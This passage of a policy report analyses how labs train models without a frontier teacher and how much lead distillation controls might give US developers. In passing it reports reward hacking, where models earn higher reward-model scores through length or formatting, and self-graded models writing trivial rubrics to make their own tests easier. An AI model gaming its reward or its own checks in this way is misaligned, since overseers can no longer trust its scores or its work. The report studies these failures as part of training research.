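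| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects | answer check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
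| Chat | reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer check produced 71% of chat training's gain on Arena-Hard, but only 45% on AlpacaEval. Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. The far larger R1-Zero had a similar weakness, following instructions much less reliably than the conventionally trained V3.

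Chat training, which used no answer key, also improved mathematics performance almost as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model rewards sound reasoning as well as pleasant prose. But other Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so chat training may only have brought out existing ability.

The judge in these tests, Qwen2-72B, may share some of the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward long answers. When Yin and colleagues corrected Arena-Hard for length and formatting, chat training still scored higher, at 77.0% to 62.8%.

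### Reward models trained on human preferences

To train a reward model, a lab typically shows people two answers to the same request x and records which one they prefer. The network gives each answer y a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ matches their choices:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

An attempt that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Once the lab has paid for the comparisons, it can score as many attempts as it likes.

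Yin and colleagues raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 61.2% without using a closed model as a grader. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. A version with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 54.0%. Each run took about three hours on eight chips, so a lab with few chips could do this.

Reward models are prone to reward hacking, for example when a model earns higher scores by writing longer answers or formatting them more tidily. A reward model also reflects only what its raters noticed. People can say which of two explanations reads better, but non-experts may not notice that one is wrong.

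### Grading against a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. It lists criteria for one particular request, each with a weight w_j. A judge model decides whether the attempt meets each criterion (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is

r = (sum of w_j c_j)/(sum of w_j)

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to reward answers in medicine and science. In one example, a patient weighing 65 kg has severely acidic blood. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the rubric requires the answer to recommend only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. Under the team's weights, an answer that used the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommended the full dose could still get 1.7 of 5.3 points,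 about a third of the reward. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points.

The team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own impression | 23.9% |
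| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by Qwen-7B | 31.9% |
| Rubrics by Qwen-72B | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| Rubrics by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by GPT-4o gave a result only 1.5 points better than rubrics written by the open model Qwen-72B. Reference answers mattered more, since o3-mini's rubrics gave a result of only 32.4% without them. A rival could therefore use an open model instead of a frontier model to write rubrics with little loss, especially if the rival has good reference answers or doctors to work from.

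GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, did the grading in every row. It also marked the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. In a separate comparison of judges, rubrics helped most with the weakest one, Qwen-7B. Adding a rubric there raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, nearly to the level reached with larger judges.

Rubrics are also useful where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalize faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

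### Letting a model grade itself

Moonshot used its own model as the judge for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. The Kimi website gives a research report as an example of work usually considered uncheckable. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several answers to a request for such work, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs. The critic uses rubrics that cover general values, known forms of reward hacking, and criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request.

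Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic using attempts at checkable tasks and their verified results. The idea is that learning to recognize correct solutions will also make the critic better at judging essays. Moonshot credits the method with broad improvements but gives no figure for its effect. No frontier model had to serve as judge, though the public preference data may have contained other models' outputs or ratings.

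*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports results for a model with 4 billion parameters in a text-based crafting game. The model succeeded in 72.3% of tasks on average when it wrote its own rubrics and graded itself, and in 73.1% when Kimi did both. After the researchers trained the model to write rubrics that distinguished successes from failures, it reached 74.8% without Kimi's help. But that training relied on the game's signal of which attempts had succeeded, and there is no such signal for essays.

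Without an outside standard, a model can also make its own test easier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write only a few trivial ones, so the paper's method also rewards the model for meeting an independent rubric.

Human writing can provide such a standard without a stronger model. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to distinguish human text from the model's, and rewarded the model for correct results and for text that the network classified as human. This improved style and structure in bug fixing and story writing while keeping the accuracy gains of ordinary RLVR. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) instead turns writing into an identification game with a checkable result. The trained model's stories were preferred to the original model's on every quality compared, most clearly on novelty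 and emotion.

For tool use, Moonshot built a simulated world instead. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 more, and had simulated users give tasks to thousands of simulated agents. A judge model kept only the runs that met each task's rubric. For software engineering, Moonshot executed the code rather than simulating the results. Yet Anthropic says Moonshot later targeted Claude's tool use in its distillation campaign. Either the simulation was not good enough, or Claude was a cheaper way to get more examples.

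### Rewards from reference answers

Sometimes a lab has one good answer to a request that many other answers would also satisfy. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns such reference answers into automatic checks. A language model lists the key points of the reference answer and picks a few keywords for each. The score for a key point is the length of the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in the reference and the attempt, divided by the larger of their two keyword counts. If the reference has four keywords and the attempt has three of them in the right order, the score is 0.75. Short Python programs check length, formatting and other features of style, and the final reward averages the scores for content and style.

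The team, most of whom work at Huawei, compared this method with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. Each score is the average of five tests of open-ended answers, one of which uses a ten-point scale.

| Training | Average score | What GPT-4o-mini supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | – |
| Random rewards | 12.6 | nothing |
| Imitating 10,000 answers | 36.3 | the answers |
| Imitating 100,000 answers | 38.5 | the answers |
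| The model's own probability of writing the reference | 36.7 | the references |
| Rubrics | 37.2 | grades |
| Open reward model (Skywork) | 37.3 | nothing |
| Keywords and style checks | 39.8 | references, keywords and checks |

The reward matters here, because random rewards had almost no effect. The best method was partly distillation from GPT-4o-mini, yet it beat the open reward model by only 2.5 points. The true difference may be smaller, since another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, was a judge and could favor answers similar to GPT-4o-mini's. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 41.0, so none of these short runs matched a full commercial training process.

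The reference answers don't have to come from a model. A lab could use reports, legal documents or medical advice written by professionals, if it can get enough of them.

### Paid experts and users

Microsoft paid for human judgement on a larger scale. It trained MAI-Thinking-1's reward model only on human ratings from several suppliers, which scored competing answers to the same request from 1 to 5. The reward model reads all the answers together and predicts their scores. Its predictions are noisier for answers later in the list, so Microsoft runs it once for each answer, rotating the order so that each comes first once, and keeps only the prediction for the first answer. The reward is the predicted probability that the answer deserves a 5.

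Human preferences were not enough to ensure safety. In one audit, the reward model still gave a score of at least 3 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Microsoft therefore gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that a safety judge rejected, so a dangerous answer could not earn partial credit as it can under a weighted rubric. For honesty, a judge compared factual claims with answers prepared through search. Confident correct answers earned the highest reward, confident errors earned the lowest, and declining to answer earned a neutral reward.

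Microsoft also used language models to grade style from 0 to 2, and found these coarse grades harder to exploit than rubrics tailored to each request. Gunjal and colleagues had found tailored rubrics better in medicine, so the best kind of grader probably depends on whether the request requires specific content in the answer.

Raters who compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude found it about as good as Sonnet 4.6 and slightly worse than Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence that a lab can buy enough human judgement to do without a frontier teacher for everyday requests, although Microsoft hasn't named all the models used as judges.

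A Chinese lab would find this route harder. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading labs in 2026 and reported that the country has no full-fledged industry selling expert data to AI developers. It has no equivalent of Scale AI, Mercor or Surge, the company that managed Microsoft's raters. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. CNAS sees this gap as a sign that Chinese labs may depend on distillation.

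Xu thinks the gap is easy to close, because labelling data is a low-margin business that anyone can enter once there is demand. If so, losing access to a teacher would be a temporary setback. He is probably right about routine labelling, but expert work may take longer to organize. A founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

Xu also argues that independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on usage data from their parent companies' products. He pointed out that Anthropic had accused only independent labs of distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all, and Xiaomi of another, so labs with large platforms evidently still want a teacher.

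Usage data also solves only part of the problem. A company can learn from its logs what people ask for and sometimes whether they were satisfied, but not how an expert would have done the work. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi ran their own users' conversations through Claude. These companies already had real requests and wanted better answers to them.

Long professional tasks are likely to be the hardest to learn without a teacher. Yin and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which a judge can read in seconds, but an expert might need two hours to assess a financial model or research report. Grading 16 attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. A lab would have to pay for a small sample of expert grades and train its own model to grade the rest. A frontier model could do that grading from the start, and might detect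 errors that the lab's own model misses.

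## How much lead do controls on distillation buy?

A developer's lead over a rival is the time the rival needs to reach a level the developer has already reached. The benefit of distillation controls is how much longer that lead is with them than without them. Researchers can roughly measure the gap between American and Chinese models, but that gap already reflects any help Chinese labs got from American models.

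### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI places models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's predicted score is then

1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can therefore appear on the same scale even if they took different tests.

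For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long ago the leading American model had been at the level of that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and 28 May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Open models lagged by an average of four months when Epoch AI treated one as level with a closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark data. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

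Two bloggers have published newer figures. The pseudonymous scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated where Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood when it came out in July. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to place the leading open models on 3 December.

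| Date | Comparison | Scale | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | ECI | 7 months on average |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter test |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Progress Index | 93 days |
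| 3 December 2026 | Amazon's open-weight Ergo and closed models | Progress Index | 177 days |

The figures come from different scales, so they don't show that the gap is closing. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 more than four months behind on the ECI but only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives heavy weight to agentic work and short coding problems. Artificial Analysis revised that index in late October, adding harder tasks and more private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro now ranks 12th with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The same model ranked fourth on the previous version. The drop fits Epoch AI's warning that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. The current gap is therefore probably longer than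 three months.

All these figures also measure how long ago the frontier was at the rival's current level, whereas a lead depends on how long the rival will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year, the rival gains 10, and the rival is 6 points behind. The frontier was at the rival's level 4.8 months ago, but the rival will need 7.2 months to reach today's frontier.

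Scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched for selected partners in April 2026. On the overall Chinese trend, it would take 11 months from launch, and on Moonshot's or Z.AI's own trend, nearly nine. Moonshot may have been faster. Scaling01 rated Mythos Preview within about a point of Claude Fable 5, and by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview launched.

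### Why the gap doesn't show distillation's share

The measured gap between Chinese and American labs doesn't show how much lead distillation controls would add. If Chinese labs are seven months behind with American teacher models and would be eight months behind without them, perfect controls would add one month to the lead. If they would be 14 months behind without them, perfect controls would double it.

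The history of the gap does not settle the matter either. In October, the American think tank SCSP published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which charts the gap in ECI points. It fell from about 26 in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up came more than a year before Anthropic first reported mass distillation of Claude. That seems to count against distillation as the cause, though Chinese labs may have been using GPT-4 at scale earlier. The later widening may reflect a shortage of chips, and the gap might have grown more without a teacher. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation.

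By scaling01's estimate, Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. Distillation would explain this, but so would the usual advantages of a follower, who can see which approaches have worked. Labs can also train for well-known tests, and scaling01 had selected the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.AI.

Comparing Moonshot with companies that can buy any chips they like doesn't clearly show how much a teacher helps. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 almost without outside models, and it was six months to a year behind the leaders. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. Moonshot has done better than either with fewer chips, possibly because it had a teacher. But Moonshot may also be a better lab, and Ergo may have had teachers too.

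### How much credit does distillation deserve?

The think tank CNAS makes the fullest public case for Washington's view that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Its main evidence is that capable, well-funded firms in one of China's most competitive markets keep paying for access and working around the blocks. CNAS argues that this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation brought them nothing. It also cites Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies must break free of their reliance on shortcuts.

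This is good evidence that distillation helps, but weak evidence of how much. Buying answers costs little compared with building chip clusters or hiring experts, so a lab would do it even to save a few weeks. A former Alibaba engineer described a similar attraction to Reuters, in the investigation published by AsiaOne, explaining that once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in its own training.

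The opposite view is that reinforcement learning produces most of a model's reasoning ability and distillation is a convenience. On this view, a teacher mainly speeds up the model's first successes, which R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 reached without one, and the lab has to solve most of the later problems itself. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) similarly takes the narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models as a sign that Chinese progress comes from talent and resources as well as distillation.

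This argument is convincing for mathematics and short programs but weaker for long professional tasks, which are harder to check. It also addresses only whether a lab can do without a teacher. The value of distillation controls depends on how much time the lab loses, and a lab that succeeds alone could still take, for example, four months longer.

Nathan Lambert takes a position between the two. In February, he wrote in Interconnects that the benefits of distillation are "very jagged". A lab with no training process for some skill can improve greatly by training on answers from the model that is best at it. But a stronger teacher sometimes makes the student unexpectedly worse, and fitting its outputs into an existing training process is a research problem. He did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

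Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today*, posted after Kimi K3 came out. He argued that a teacher is most useful when a lab enters a new field, and gave the physics benchmark CritPt as an example because American models were far ahead there. The lab could start by imitating a set of frontier answers, but would then need a long process of filtering, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. As labs spend more on that process, the imitation step contributes less to the result. The most useful teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model than the leading one. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, which used other models' traces, so he knows the method at first hand but also has an interest in its acceptance.

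Lambert also doubted that Claude Fable 5 had much effect on Kimi K3, contrary to the US agencies' advisory. The dates support his view, since Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, according to scaling01. In that time, Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers to K3's training data, but it could hardly have built K3's main abilities on them. Earlier Claude models could have contributed much more.

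Sokhansanj doubted how much distillation matters, partly because DeepSeek was strong despite its few recorded queries to Claude. That comparison now supports the argument less well, because Moonshot, whose recorded total has grown to more than 23 million exchanges, has since produced the leading Chinese model. But Alibaba has not overtaken Moonshot, despite a recorded total of 151 million. These totals cover different periods, include only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and exclude queries to other teacher models. There are also too few companies to show how strongly querying Claude is linked to building a strong model, or whether the two are linked at all.

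### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A better test is what happens when a lab loses access to its teacher model, and Reuters published the first reports of such a case on 26 November. According to The Business Times, two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

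The same person said that Z.AI had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule on renting chips abroad could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Safeguards may therefore explain some of the roughly one-month slip from November to December, while the chip rule would account for most of any later delay.

Nearly all the delay expected at Moonshot would come from losing access to chips. Constantin reported that the person who told Reuters safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work gave no length of time, and called Google's and Meta's latest models attractive substitutes. If Moonshot lost all the computing power it rents overseas, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is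 less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

The claim that safeguards caused delays rests on one anonymous person at each company, and neither company responded to Reuters. Someone close to a late project has reason to blame Washington or Anthropic instead of the engineers. But admitting that a company relied on distillation makes it look bad and could bring sanctions, so the account is somewhat more credible. Even if the sources are right, GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in the meantime. Projects of that size often run into trouble.

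A missed release date is also an imperfect measure of lost ability. A lab can release a weaker model on time, or hold back a good one for reasons unrelated to its training. The safeguards may take time to have an effect, because labs keep the answers they have already collected. Moonshot can keep training on its 23 million exchanges, although they will become less useful as frontier models improve.

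### A rough calculation of the delay

A simple calculation can show what delay to expect from a given saving in compute. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Effective compute is the number of operations a lab performs multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so a lab that doubles both has four times as much. Suppose a rival's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that without a teacher it needs k times as much to reach a certain level. It gets there t years later, when growth has made up the difference:

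g^t = k, so t = ln(k)/ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If the rival's supply of chips stays the same, g is 6. If its training compute also triples each year, close to the growth Epoch AI measured for the largest Chinese models, g is 18.

| Compute a teacher saves (k) | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 18 |
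|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 3 times | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 times | 10.8 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 9.6 months |

If k is 3, the delay is about five to seven months. That value fits Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate but may be too high for a lab that sees only final answers. The right-hand column also shows that chip controls lengthen the delay, because a rival with a growing supply of chips recovers from the loss of a teacher sooner than one with a fixed supply.

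The table's figures apply only if the controls leave the rival with no teacher at all. If a frontier teacher saves a factor of 3 and the best substitute saves a factor of 2, the rival loses only a factor of 1.5, a delay of about two or three months. The one-month slip at Z.AI would correspond to a factor of only about 1.2 or 1.3, even if safeguards caused all of it.

The formula fails if something other than compute limits the rival. Recruiting doctors to write rubrics or rebuilding websites as practice environments takes months, however many chips a lab has. The formula also uses a single value of k, although k may be close to 1 in competition mathematics and far higher on tasks where the rival's own model almost never succeeds. If the model never succeeds, more attempts won't help, so no finite k applies.

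Growth is not steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If a rival's effective compute grew at twice the present exponential rate, g would be squared and every delay in the table would halve. The estimate of sixfold growth in efficiency may also be too high for a lab without a teacher, since some of a Chinese lab's past efficiency gains may have come from its teachers.

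The most important assumption is that a teacher gives a one-time saving, so a rival that loses its teacher falls behind by a fixed number of months. CNAS argues that the benefits compound from one generation to the next. If so, losing a teacher would reduce g. If g fell from 18 to 12, the rival would need 14 months to make what had been a year's progress, and it would fall another two months behind each time. A delay of a few months in 2027 could then grow to a year or more by the early 2030s. Experiments that compare one training run with another can't distinguish these two cases.

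### What could shorten the lead

The most obvious way for a rival to recover is to switch to another teacher. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows that controls leave gaps when only some companies enforce them well. Even if all the closed services were unusable, labs could still download open models. Amazon's Ergo matches June's Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's scale and, unlike Claude, gives labs its full token probabilities.

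Most Chinese labs have an even better teacher, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the closed frontier by the same measure. Controls on Claude and GPT therefore do little to hold back second-tier Chinese labs as long as Moonshot keeps publishing strong models. They hold Moonshot back more, because it has no stronger open model to learn from. If Moonshot slowed down, the whole group would too, but Moonshot is also the lab most likely to have the staff and training systems to work without a teacher.

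Losing access to a teacher model may also push a lab to improve. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs, AsiaOne reported. Cheap answers from American models reduce the incentive to build a Chinese industry for expert data, and blocking them restores it. The chip shortage has already pushed labs to adapt. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models of 2 to 3 trillion. Adapting to distillation controls would take time, so the controls would probably add most to the American lead in their first year or two.

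### What could lengthen it

The surest way to stop rivals from distilling a model is to withhold access to it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got no comparable model until Fable 5 in June. Outsiders had little or nothing to copy for three and a half months. Withholding a model also hides part of the lead, because published estimates of the gap compare Chinese models only with American models that outsiders have been able to test.

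Even so, withholding a model doesn't protect every ability for long. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from 100 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 6% of its attempts and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic published these results less than six months after launching Mythos Preview. Z.AI could have learned something from Fable 5, but it probably had no chance to query Mythos Preview, the model it came close to matching. A rival can therefore be much closer in a single dangerous skill than its overall score suggests.

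AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen the lead far more. 祁 argues that this is why American companies have pulled ahead again in the second half of 2026. The evidence has changed quickly. In September, JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the companies' published figures were not strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration, though he saw signs that researchers were getting a lot of value from AI. In November, the evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was the most likely cause of most of the speed-up.

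A lag measured in months can mislead if the frontier speeds up. A rival that stays 6 points behind is 4.8 months behind when the frontier gains 15 points a year, but only 2.4 months behind when it gains 30. The lag halves although the rival is no closer in points. Distillation also matters more in this situation, because a lab that copies skill at programming and research can use it to speed up its own work. According to CNAS, MiniMax already credits its M2.7 model with helping to train itself.

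American companies might instead slow down deliberately to gain time for safety work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the relevant gap would then be the one that remained during the slowdown. It separates Chinese capabilities built on China's own chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States, and singles out distillation as plausibly important and comparatively easy to fix. During a slowdown, distillation would help a rival reach the level of the last model it could query, but would help much less beyond that level. Distillation controls could therefore delay the rival's arrival at the frontier by some months, but would do little to stop it from going further on its own.
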